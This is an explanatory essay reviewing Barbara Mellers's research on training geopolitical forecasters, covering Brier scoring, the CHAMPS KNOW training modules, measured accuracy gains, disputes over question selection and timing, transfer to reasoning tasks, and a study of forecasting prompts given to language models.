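# Barbara Mellers's research on training forecasters, and how far it generalizes

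## What were the forecasters taught, and how was their accuracy measured?

Barbara Mellers is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies judgment and decision making. She and her colleague Philip Tetlock led the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in four forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournaments to find better ways of eliciting probabilities from crowds and combining them. Five university teams took part, and the Good Judgment Project won every year by a wide margin, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). The project's approach included a lesson in probabilistic reasoning that took less than an hour.

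Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit the win to the training lesson, teams and prediction markets, elite groups of the best forecasters, and the algorithms that combined everyone's estimates. The win therefore proves little about training by itself. To measure training's effect separately, the team ran experiments inside the tournament, randomly assigning volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or with others. Members of the elite groups, the "superforecasters," were instead chosen for finishing in the top 2% of a tournament year, so their scores reflect talent and teamwork as well as anything they had learned.

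The team began the first year with 2,246 volunteers, recruited through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that participants needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Of those who qualified, 83% were men, so the group was not a cross-section of the public. Anyone who answered enough questions received a flat payment ($150 in the first year, $250 in the second) regardless of accuracy, and the only reward for accuracy was a place on a leader board.

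The questions covered topics such as elections, wars, treaties and credit ratings, and each had a deadline. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. The first two years produced 199 scored questions, which stayed open for 2 to 418 days, with an average of 102. Most had two possible outcomes, and some had as many as five. Volunteers chose which questions to answer and could revise their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed.

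### Scoring a forecast

IARPA judged forecasts by the Brier score. For each possible outcome, take the probability the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the sum of those squares. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Mellers and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts 90% on an event, and so 10% on its not happening:

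- If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.
- If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

Someone who says 50% gets 0.5 either way.

Under this scoring rule, where lower scores are better, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports f, her expected score is 2(f − p)² + 2p(1 − p). She cannot control the second term, and the first is smallest when f equals p. The rule also penalizes misplaced certainty heavily. Moving a forecast from 90% to 99% improves the score by about 0.02 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.34 if it does not.

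Forecasters also scored better if they reached the right answer early. Each forecast stood until the forecaster changed it or the question closed, and the score for a question was the average of its daily scores. If an event happened, a forecaster who had given it a 60% chance for fifty days and then 90% for another fifty would average 0.17, halfway between the daily scores of 0.32 and 0.02.

Volunteers chose which questions to answer, so a raw average would have favored anyone who answered only easy ones. The researchers therefore standardized each person's score on a question relative to the mean score on that question. A standardized score of zero is average, and a negative score is better than average. These scores can be used to compare people, but they do not show how accurate anyone was in absolute terms.

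Two forecasters can earn the same Brier score for different reasons, and the usual way to separate those reasons is to split the score into parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + variability

Calibration is the gap between stated probabilities and what happened. It is zero if events given a 70% chance occur 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. Higher resolution lowers the score, and lower scores are better. Variability depends only on the events, not on the forecaster's skill. Mellers and colleagues point out, for example, that rain is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson.

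In symbols, put all forecasts of the same probability fₖ into a group k. Let nₖ be the number of forecasts in the group, ōₖ the share of them for which the event happened, N the total number of forecasts and ō the share of events that happened overall. Then:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

For a yes-or-no question, this formula counts only one outcome, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Doubling every term gives the version that runs from 0 to 2.

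In an invented example, a forecaster gives 50 events an 80% chance, and 35 of them (70%) happen. She gives another 50 a 20% chance, and 5 of them (10%) happen. Overall, 40% of the events happen. Her calibration term is 0.01, because she was off by ten points in each group. Her resolution is 0.09 and the variability is 0.24, so her score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16, or 0.32 on the tournament's scale. A colleague who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.24, which is worse, because his resolution would be zero. To be useful, a lesson has to improve either calibration or resolution without worsening the other.

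### What the training contained

The training content changed every year. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes two competing modules from the first year, each about 45 minutes long. One taught scenario thinking under the acronym QUEST: question your views, use plausible best and worst cases, explore assumptions, consider several of them, and take heed of biases. This module closely resembled training that intelligence analysts already received. The other taught probabilistic reasoning under the acronym CHAMP.

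Chang and colleagues report that the team merged the two in the second year. Mellers and colleagues call the result simply "probability training." *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, reproduces the module's text in its supplement. The text follows the CHAMP outline but keeps some of the scenario material, such as a branching diagram of possible futures and a quiz question about probabilities that add up to more than 1.

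In the third year, the team introduced CHAMPS KNOW, which added an S and four principles drawn from political science. The team also rewrote several old principles after watching its best forecasters, so the same letter can stand for different advice in different years.

| Letter | CHAMP (years 1 and 2) | CHAMPS KNOW (years 3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes | Comparison classes |
| H | Historical trends | Hunt for the right information |
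| A | Averaging | Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate |
| M | Mathematical models | Mathematical and statistical models |
| P | Predictable biases | Post-mortem analysis |
| S | (none) | Year 3: select the right questions to answer. Year 4: select the right level of effort for each question |
| K | (none) | Know the power players and their preferences |
| N | (none) | Norms and protocols of institutions |
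| O | (none) | Other perspectives should inform forecasts |
| W | (none) | Wildcards, accidents and black swans |

Averaging and common biases lost their letters but stayed in the lessons.

The first principle, comparison classes, is to begin with how often similar things have happened. The second-year module applies it to the question of whether the House of Saud would still rule Saudi Arabia on March 1, 2013. Autocracies that have lasted more than fifty years nearly always last another year, perhaps 90% of the time, which is a much better starting estimate than the 50% that someone who knows nothing about the kingdom might give. The forecaster then learns that the king is ill. Suppose he has a 25% chance of dying before the deadline, and the regime has a 20% chance of collapse if he dies and 10% if he lives. The overall chance of collapse is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 12.5%, which leaves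 an 87.5% chance of survival, so the news lowers the estimate by only 2.5 percentage points.

Hunting for information means looking for evidence that bears on the question, including other people's published forecasts. Adjusting means revising an estimate as news arrives, and also when none does, since an event with a deadline usually becomes less likely as the deadline approaches. The module's example is a question about a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea. If such clashes occur in 20% of five-month periods, a forecaster who has heard no relevant news should lower the estimate to perhaps 4% by the last few weeks. Many of the best forecasters did roughly this in 2011. Then a Chinese fishing captain stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death in December, and they received very bad scores, though the trainers still considered their reasoning sound.

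The training module advises forecasters to use models' predictions with caution where they exist, and otherwise to look at the variables that go into the models. For Barack Obama's re-election in 2012, it supposes that incumbency suggests a 65% chance, approval ratings 50% and the economy 45%, and takes the simple average, 53%. Forecasters could average the estimates of disagreeing experts in the same way. A post-mortem is a review, after a question closes, of what went right or wrong.

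The S principle was about where to spend effort. In the third year, the team advised forecasters to pick questions on which they had some advantage. In the fourth, it asked them to decide how much work each question deserved.

The KNOW principles deal with politics. A forecaster should ask who has the power to decide the matter and what they want (K), and what rules and customs bind the institutions involved (N). She should also look at the question from other political viewpoints (O) and allow for unforeseen accidents and shocks (W).

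Trainees also had to practice. The second-year module included questions about whether they tended to make extreme predictions, to be too timid, or to give higher odds to outcomes they wanted. It ended with thirty true-or-false general-knowledge questions, each with a confidence rating, so that trainees could see their calibration and resolution before the tournament started. From the third year, the lessons included short quizzes throughout.

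### The base rate for Iraq's weapons

Chang and colleagues illustrate the comparison-class principle with the intelligence failure that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The American case for invading relied on high-confidence estimates that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had none. Chang and colleagues found no sign that the analysts had asked how common such weapons were. At the time, seven countries acknowledged having nuclear weapons and an eighth was suspected of having them, which makes 8 of 194 countries, or about 4%. Including chemical and biological weapons raises the count to 26 of 194, or about 13%. In the Middle East alone, the figure was 3 of 18, or about 17%.

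These numbers can be used to calculate how strong the other evidence had to be, though none of them shows that Iraq was unarmed. A starting probability of 3 in 18 means odds of 1 to 5. To reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, analysts would have needed evidence 95 times as likely to turn up if Iraq had the weapons as if it did not. Starting from 26 in 194, they would have needed a ratio of about 123. Satellite photographs and defectors' stories might in principle add up to that much, but someone ought to have checked. Chang and colleagues claim only that the gap should have made the analysts hesitate.

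The figures are also rough. They count countries that had weapons, but the authors' question was how often a country without them acquires them in a given period. Iraq was far from typical of any of these classes, since it had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and a class of countries with that sort of history would have produced a higher rate. With only 18 countries in the regional class, one more armed state would have raised the rate by more than five percentage points. The authors also chose the case knowing how it turned out.

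Choosing a comparison class is a general problem in forecasting. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues accept that some risks, such as a cyberattack that leaves the United States defenseless, may have no comparison class, and that forecasters must then rely on degrees of belief. They also note the opposite view, that every event is unique in some way and everything depends on how one defines the class. The training taught forecasters to use a base rate wherever they could find an acceptable one.

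### Earlier attempts to reduce bias

Psychologists had been trying to improve probability judgments for decades, and Chang and colleagues sort the attempts into four kinds. The easiest is to tell people about biases such as overconfidence. A second is to teach a procedure, such as considering the opposite of one's first conclusion or starting from a comparison class. A third is to give people feedback on their judgments after each trial, which improved calibration and resolution in several studies. The fourth is to change the format of the problem, for example by replacing "a 1% chance" with "10 people in 1,000," which many people find easier to reason about.

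Telling people about biases had the weakest record, and the authors had reason to expect this, because people keep making intuitive errors even when they can define them. To benefit from a lecture on overconfidence, a person who feels sure must suspect that the lecture applies at that moment, and then deliberately override the feeling. Procedures require less self-awareness, because a forecaster can look up a base rate whether or not she feels biased.

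CHAMPS KNOW mostly teaches procedure, with some instruction about biases and some feedback from quizzes. Forecasters could also see their tournament scores, but so could the untrained group, so score feedback alone cannot explain a difference between the groups. Earlier experiments had often given students a single session on one bias, whereas this one followed motivated adults for months as they forecast questions whose answers nobody yet knew. The team built the module to win a tournament, drew on whatever research looked useful, and taught the principles as a package instead of testing each one separately, so the experiment gives less precise evidence about what caused any improvement.

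## How much did training and practice improve accuracy?

Trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones in all four years of the tournament. Chang and colleagues estimated that the trained group's Brier scores were 6% to 12% lower than the untrained group's. Researchers now disagree about whether training made people better at judging probabilities or changed which questions they answered and when.

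### The first two years

In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups averaging 177 people each. The groups combined three kinds of training (none, scenario or probability) with three ways of working: alone, alone but able to see how other people's forecasts were spread, or in online teams of up to 25. Because assignment was random, the trained and untrained groups should have been about equally good at forecasting before training.

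In the second year, the team dropped two conditions: scenario training, and working alone while seeing other people's forecasts. It randomly reassigned the returning forecasters from those conditions and left the others where they were, except for the new superforecasters. People who had taken scenario training went into either probability training or no training, so the "untrained" group included some people who had been trained the year before. This would tend to hide any benefit of training.

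Both kinds of training improved accuracy in the first year, and probability training improved it more. Probability training helped again in the second year. The results held when Mellers and colleagues used two other scoring rules, one harsher than the Brier score on extreme overconfidence and one more lenient.

The second-year benefit looks weaker when forecasts are split by timing. For questions that stayed open at least a month, the researchers compared forecasts from the first week, the middle two weeks and the last week. In the first year, training helped in all three periods. In the second, it made a statistically significant difference only in the middle two weeks. The average Brier scores for the second year were:

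| Group in year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Among people working alone, trained forecasters did better than untrained ones in every period, by 0.02 to 0.04. In teams, trained forecasters did better in the middle weeks, no better in the last week and slightly worse in the first. Teamwork had a larger effect than training, since untrained people in teams beat trained people working alone in all three periods.

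The superforecasters did far better than anyone else, but their scores are not evidence that training improves accuracy. The research team chose the five best people from each of 12 first-year groups (the nine above and three that traded in prediction markets), so a third of the superforecasters came from groups that had received no training. They also made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

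Training improved calibration and resolution, the two components of the Brier score that depend on skill, though the evidence is stronger for resolution. The p-value for resolution (the probability of a difference at least this large if training had no effect) was below 0.001 in both years. The p-value for calibration was 0.04 in the first year. Mellers and colleagues report a value below 0.05 for the second year, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.052.

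Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied overconfidence in 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. On average, forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 3 percentage points. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training combined with teamwork reduced it to 1 point.

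Halving a 3-point error cannot explain much of the improvement in Brier scores. If every forecast on a yes-or-no question were 3 points too confident, the average score would be 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018 worse, whereas the scores of trained people working alone improved by 0.02 to 0.04. Overconfidence actually worsened scores by more than 0.0018, because the errors were concentrated in the most confident forecasts. For example, when people said 100% early in the life of a question, they were right only about 70% of the time. Even so, better resolution probably accounts for most of the improvement.

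### All four years

Chang and colleagues extended the comparison to all four years, looking at people who forecast individually. The table gives average Brier scores, with the number of people in brackets.

| Year | Training | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (113) | 11% |
| 2 | Combined module | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
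| 3 | CHAMPS KNOW | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 4 | CHAMPS KNOW | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The abstract gives the range as 6 to 11%, which leaves out the 12% in year 2. The text on year 4 swaps the two groups' labels, which makes the untrained group seem more accurate, but the paper's tables consistently show that the trained group was more accurate.

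The gains were modest. The best year's improvement was like putting 59% instead of 56% on the correct outcome of a yes-or-no question, which lowers a forecaster's score from about 0.39 to about 0.34. Individual scores also varied a good deal. If scores follow a bell curve, the published averages and standard deviations imply that a randomly chosen trained forecaster would beat a randomly chosen untrained one about 66% of the time in year 2 and 58% in year 4, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

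Trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones at both the start and the end of each tournament year, which ran for about nine months. People with higher scores on tests of cognitive ability were also more accurate, but after the first year there was no sign that training helped them more or less than it helped others. Training, ability, motivation and the number of forecasts per question together explained only 10 to 20% of the variation in accuracy.

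The team used CHAMPS KNOW only in years 3 and 4, which had the two smallest gains. The questions and participants had also changed, so the smaller gains do not show that the new module was worse than the old ones. Many of the year 3 trainees had also taken earlier versions of the module, so newcomers provide the cleanest test of CHAMPS KNOW. Trained newcomers scored 3% better than untrained newcomers in year 3 and 7% better in year 4, but neither difference was statistically significant.

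These groups included only 44 trained newcomers in year 3 and 88 in year 4. Combining the two years, with more weight on the more precise result, gives a difference of about 0.06 in standardized scores, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.12. CHAMPS KNOW probably helped people who had taken no earlier version, but the benefit could have been very small. Chang and colleagues suggest that longer training would help more, but they did not test this.

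Chang and colleagues also dropped everyone who forecast on 30 or fewer questions in a year. They reasoned that these people had not qualified for payment, could not return the following year and probably had not taken the task seriously. But they dropped them after randomly assigning people to training, which can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

Training may have affected who passed the threshold. Mellers and colleagues found that trained forecasters attempted fewer questions than untrained ones in the first year. Chang and colleagues' sample for that year includes 152 untrained people, 119 with probability training and 113 with scenario training. If less committed trainees were more likely to drop out, the training would look more effective than it was. The 2014 analysis partly addresses this concern, because it included nearly all of the 1,593 volunteers and still found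 a benefit, but it does not cover the years when CHAMPS KNOW was used.

### Which principles went with accuracy?

In year 4, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used. They wrote 6,714 explanations and ticked at least one box on 69% of them. Forecasts with the comparison classes box ticked had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.42 for all forecasts with a ticked box and 0.37 for those without one. When Chang and colleagues analyzed the ten principles together, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better accuracy.

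Two principles, post-mortems and considering other perspectives, were associated with worse accuracy. People usually conduct a post-mortem after a forecast has gone wrong, so bad forecasts probably led to post-mortems rather than the reverse. The remaining political principles, as a group, made no detectable difference.

The result for comparison classes is also only a correlation, because forecasters decided when to use the principle and when to tick the box. Those who thought of looking up a base rate may already have been better forecasters. They may also have used base rates mainly where good ones were available. Only 580 explanations, about 9% of the total, cited the principle. The analysis also treated every explanation as independent even though one person could write many, which makes the results look more certain than they are. To find out which principles work, researchers would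 have to teach different ones to randomly chosen groups.

### Does practice help?

A previous year in the tournament did not, by itself, make people more accurate. Among untrained forecasters, veterans and newcomers both averaged 0.39 in year 2. In year 3, veterans did worse, averaging 0.36 to the newcomers' 0.33.

These comparisons may understate the value of experience. They excluded the best veterans, who had become superforecasters. In year 3, the pool also gained people from the rival research teams, who may have been new to the Good Judgment Project but not to forecasting.

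People who made more forecasts per question, which Chang and colleagues call "targeted practice," tended to be more accurate. Trained and untrained people made similar numbers of forecasts in total, but trained people made more on each question. In year 1, people with probability training averaged 1.58 forecasts per question, against 1.35 for untrained people. In year 3, the averages were 4.27 for trained people and 1.90 for untrained people. Training might therefore work partly by encouraging people to return to a question and revise their answer.

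Chang and colleagues tested this idea with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. They say that the results support the idea in three of the four years, but the tests they report support it in only two:

- **Year 1:** Extra forecasts accounted for an improvement of about 0.02 in standardized scores, when the whole gap between trained and untrained people was about 0.12.
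- **Year 2:** People who forecast more often were more accurate, but training did not significantly increase how often people forecast. The effect through extra forecasts was not significant.
- **Year 3:** The estimate was again 0.02, out of a gap of about 0.09. This result was borderline, with a p-value of 0.05.
- **Year 4:** Neither link was significant.

Even in years 1 and 3, the evidence that practice improved accuracy is weak, because the team never assigned anyone to forecast more often. Enthusiastic or well-informed people may revise their forecasts more and also be more accurate for other reasons. Revising also improves a score without any learning, because the forecast keeps up with the news. The number of forecasts per question may therefore measure attention more than practice.

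### Did training improve judgment or strategy?

Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reanalyzed the first two years of data and disputed the 2014 conclusions. They argued that forecasters in the tournament could get better scores by picking easier questions, or by waiting until the outcome was nearly clear, without being any better at judging probabilities.

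If training led people to start forecasting a question somewhat later, their scores could improve for that reason alone. A forecaster's score covers only the days on which she had a forecast in place, and later days are easier. In year 2, untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 on forecasts from a question's first week and 0.26 on those from its last. That difference of 0.20 is five times the largest gap between trained and untrained people working alone in the same period.

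To separate strategy from ability, Hauenstein and colleagues used item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists use to score tests. In a standard version for right-or-wrong answers, the probability that a person answers an item correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates people of higher and lower ability. Ability is "latent," meaning researchers must infer it from the pattern of answers rather than observe it. Because the model also estimates difficulty, researchers can use it to compare people who answered different questions. Forecasting versions of the model are adapted to handle answers given as probabilities.

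Hauenstein and colleagues modeled forecasting ability separately from two strategic factors, which questions people chose to forecast and when they forecast them. In the first two years, the best-fitting models included at least one variable for these factors. With those variables included, the effects of training and teamwork on ability shrank, largely disappeared or, in some cases, reversed. Superforecasters also differed from other people on the strategic factors, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from better judgment.

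Item response theory does not by itself overturn the earlier findings. In *An IRT forecasting model* (2017), Bo, Budescu and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, had already fitted an item response model to the project's forecasts. The model allowed for differences between questions, and its estimates of ability correlated highly with Brier scores. The dispute is mainly about whether selection and timing are part of forecasting ability.

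In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers argues that choosing and timing forecasts well are "not bugs but features or skills that accurate forecasters must have." Random assignment gives her argument some support. If trained people chose or timed their forecasts differently from untrained people, training probably caused the difference, and a model that adjusts for that difference also removes part of the effect of training.

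Whether training improves a forecaster's judgment on a given question, as Hauenstein and colleagues asked, still matters in practice. An intelligence analyst who must answer her boss's question the day he asks it can't choose a different question or wait, so learning when to do either wouldn't help her.

In 2014, Mellers and colleagues used standardized scores, which remove the advantage of choosing questions that everyone finds easy, but not the advantage of choosing questions that one knows a lot about. They also controlled for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question, and training still had a significant effect in both years.

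These controls are evidence that timing does not explain the whole benefit, but they may not account for every aspect of timing, such as whether people revised their forecasts early or late. The comparison by period, another rough control for timing, supports a training effect throughout the first year but in only one of three periods in the second.

Mellers has proposed an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers on opposing sides carry out together. All forecasters would answer the same questions within the same period, while the researchers varied training and teamwork. The Mack Institute, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, lists the project as a funded research proposal and gives no results. If trained forecasters were still more accurate, differences in question choice and timing could not explain their advantage. If they were not, training might still be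 useful, but mainly to people who can decide what to forecast and when.

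## Do the skills and lessons carry over to other reasoning tasks and to AI forecasters?

If the training improved people's judgment, and not just their tournament strategy, it should also help them with other kinds of reasoning. The tournament experiments measured only forecasts, so they cannot show whether it does. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested the related idea that people who forecast accurately also do better on laboratory reasoning problems.

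### Four standards of judgment

Psychologists often evaluate judgment against two standards. Correspondence is agreement with what happens, which a Brier score measures. Coherence is agreement with the rules of probability and logic. A person can meet one standard without the other. For example, someone who gives a 90% chance of rain in the Sahara tomorrow and a 10% chance of no rain is coherent but probably inaccurate.

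Many judgments, such as a teacher's grade or a judge's sentence, have no right answer. Researchers instead use two "silver standards," consistency (judging similar cases similarly) and discrimination (judging different cases differently). Mellers and colleagues describe a test of consistency in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates for a repeated case were within 10 percentage points of each other 62% of the time and more than 20 points apart 13% of the time.

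Earlier studies had mostly found weak links between coherence and correspondence. But several research groups had made combined forecasts more accurate, sometimes by over 30%, by giving more weight to people who answered other problems coherently.

### The two surveys

The first survey had responses from 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 University of Pennsylvania undergraduates. The second, six months later, had responses from 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates. Some forecasters took both, including 52 of the superforecasters, so the second survey was only partly a fresh test. The regular forecasters had competed in the same tournaments, but they worked alone and received no training. The undergraduates had no forecasting experience.

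The second survey tested coherence with five problems that call for Bayes' rule, the formula for combining a base rate with new evidence. In one, a device screens engine parts for cracks. Ten parts in 1,000 are cracked, and the device flags 9 of those 10, along with 10 of the 990 sound parts. How likely is a flagged part to be cracked?

The device flags 9 + 10 = 19 parts, and 9 of them are cracked, so the answer is 9/19, or about 47%. In the form of Bayes' rule:

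P(cracked | flagged) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 10/990) = 0.009 / 0.019 ≈ 0.47

People who ignore how rare cracks are tend to answer 90%. The table gives the share of each group that came within one percentage point of the right answer.

| Problem | Right answer | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked engine part | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
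| Which urn a ball came from | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Breast cancer after a positive mammogram | 8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Which jar a cookie came from | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV after a positive test | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters did significantly better on every problem, but those who got a problem wrong missed by about as much as everyone else. On the engine problem, their average error was 34 percentage points, compared with 37 for regular forecasters and 36 for undergraduates. More superforecasters evidently knew Bayes' rule or worked it out, but those who didn't were no better at estimating the answer by intuition. Some may have learned the method in the tournament, since the training included worked examples of this kind.

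The first survey tested whether people look for the right evidence. In one task, an enemy message has arrived in the Alpha cipher on a low frequency, and the player must work out whether the Red or the Blue team sent it. She may steal two of four logs, each of which records how often one team uses one cipher or frequency. The sensible choice is two logs that cover the same feature for both teams, because knowing how often Red uses Alpha is little help without knowing how often Blue does. Two of the six possible pairs do this, so random choice would pick one of them 33% of the time. Superforecasters did so 41% of the time, regular forecasters 36% and undergraduates 32%. Only the superforecasters did significantly better than chance, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

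Two medical problems separated the groups more clearly. In one, a patient has an 80% chance of one disease and a 20% chance of another, and the doctor must choose between two tests. The first is positive in 90% of people with the more likely disease and 20% of those without it. The second is positive in 90% of people with the less likely disease and 10% of those without it. The second test is better because it would lead to the right treatment 90% of the time, compared with 88% for the first (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8). Many people choose the first because it is more likely to confirm what they already suspect. Among superforecasters, 77% chose the second test, compared with 63% of regular forecasters and 54% of undergraduates.

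The other problem offered a scan whose result could not change the treatment. Superforecasters declined the scan 71% of the time, regular forecasters 63%, and undergraduates 38%. The difference between superforecasters and regular forecasters was not significant.

### What does "likely" mean?

Both surveys used probability words to test the silver standards. Participants read, for example, that China was "likely" to seize a disputed reef in the South China Sea by the end of 2014. They then gave the number they thought the phrase conveyed, along with the lowest and highest plausible numbers. The surveys used five phrases, from "almost impossible" to "almost certain," and five events.

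Superforecasters distinguished more sharply between the phrases. In the second survey, each step up the scale of five phrases raised their estimates by about 18 percentage points, compared with 13 for regular forecasters and 9 for undergraduates.

The results for consistency were mixed. A consistent reader should give "likely" about the same number whatever the event, but the event shifted superforecasters' readings about as much as other people's. Superforecasters gave narrower plausible ranges in 5 of 10 comparisons with the other groups in the first survey and in all 10 in the second. In the second survey, their range for "almost certain" spanned 20 points, while regular forecasters' spanned 32 and undergraduates' 39. However, a narrow range indicates precision more than consistency. Unlike the doctors, the people surveyed never rated the same statement twice, so the surveys didn't test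 consistency directly.

Some of the events were far in the future, such as a commercially available HIV vaccine by January 2030 and private trips to the moon by January 2040. Participants interpreted someone else's words rather than forecasting these events, so their answers don't show how accurately they could forecast that far ahead.

### Is good judgment a single skill?

Mellers and colleagues suggest that good judgment may be more of a single skill than psychologists had thought. In each of two surveys, they correlated people's scores for coherence, consistency and discrimination. The six correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.39 and averaged 0.20. Five were statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.20 means one score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in another.

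The researchers then combined each person's results into one score and correlated it with whether the person was a superforecaster. These correlations were much higher, at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Combining several noisy measures cancels some of the noise, and superforecasters were an extreme group. Adjusting for measurement error raised the correlations to 0.73 and 0.84 (the paper's discussion gives the second as 0.82).

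The adjusted figures depend on the doubtful assumption that all disagreement among the parts of the combined score is measurement error. The adjustment divides each correlation by the square root of the score's reliability, which the researchers estimated from how closely those parts agreed. The published figures imply reliabilities of only about 0.40 and 0.51. If coherence, consistency and discrimination are separate skills, the parts should disagree even without measurement error, so the adjustment assumes much of what the researchers wanted to show.

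The unadjusted correlations may also partly reflect age and education, because the analysis grouped regular forecasters and undergraduates together as "others." Undergraduates made up 55% of that group in the first survey and 67% in the second. They were about 20 years old and had no degrees, whereas the forecasters all had degrees and were 37 on average.

Even the comparison with regular forecasters cannot show that training transfers. Superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy, worked in teams, and some had training, and any of these differences could have produced the gaps. People who already knew Bayes' rule may also have been more likely to become superforecasters. The surveys are good evidence that several reasoning skills tend to occur in the same people, which would be useful when hiring forecasters. To find out whether training transfers, researchers would have to assign it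 at random and then test people on problems it didn't cover.

Intelligence could explain some of the overlap. In the tournaments, scores on a test of abstract reasoning correlated at 0.23 with forecasting accuracy. Mellers and colleagues also cite correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 between IQ and tests of rational thinking. These correlations are too low for good judgment and intelligence to be the same thing, but the survey comparisons did not adjust for intelligence. Mellers and colleagues still end the paper by asserting that good judgment "can be learned, honed, and sharpened." The tournaments' randomized experiments provide some support for this in forecasting, though Hauenstein and colleagues dispute it, and the surveys provide no support for it in other tasks.

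### Giving the same advice to language models

Researchers can test forecasting advice more cheaply on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by adding it to the prompt (the instructions a model receives). Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), including Mellers and Tetlock, did this in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B the same 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public test. The questions closed in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended.

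In the control prompt, the researchers asked only for a probability. In each of 37 other prompts, they added or changed one idea from research on AI, forecasting or human judgment. They put every question to every model with every prompt, and only about 3% of the forecasts were missing, mostly because a model refused to answer. Differences in accuracy should therefore come mainly from the prompts. This is a better test of individual principles than the tick boxes in the tournament, where people chose which principles to use.

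The table shows how some of the prompts changed the models' Brier scores, with negative changes being improvements. The scores run from 0 to 1, half the range of the tournament's scores.

| Advice in the prompt | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016* |
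| State a general principle that could guide the answer | −0.011 | −0.015* |
| Imagine how the event did and did not come about | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| Combine several comparison classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| You are a superforecaster | −0.001 | −0.006 |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Update step by step using Bayes' rule | +0.030* | +0.025* |
| Propose five answers and select the best | +0.033* | +0.028* |

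*Statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts tested.

In the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and between models, no prompt significantly improved accuracy. A simpler analysis found three small improvements, but it is less trustworthy because it treated all the forecasts as independent even though the four models answered the same questions. The main analysis has a problem too, as its published p-values appear to have been corrected twice for multiple tests. The prompt about 100 similar cases has a z-score of −2.56, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, but the paper gives 0.128 before correction and 0.774 after. With a single correction, the improvement is still not significant.

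Prompting models to use base rates may still help slightly. On the tournament's scale, the first two prompts in the table improved scores by 0.02 to 0.03 in the main analysis, while human training improved them by 0.02 to 0.05. This comparison is rough because the questions were different. Using base rates was also the only principle associated with better accuracy among trained humans. Warnings about overconfidence didn't help the models, much as telling people about biases has usually done little to help them.

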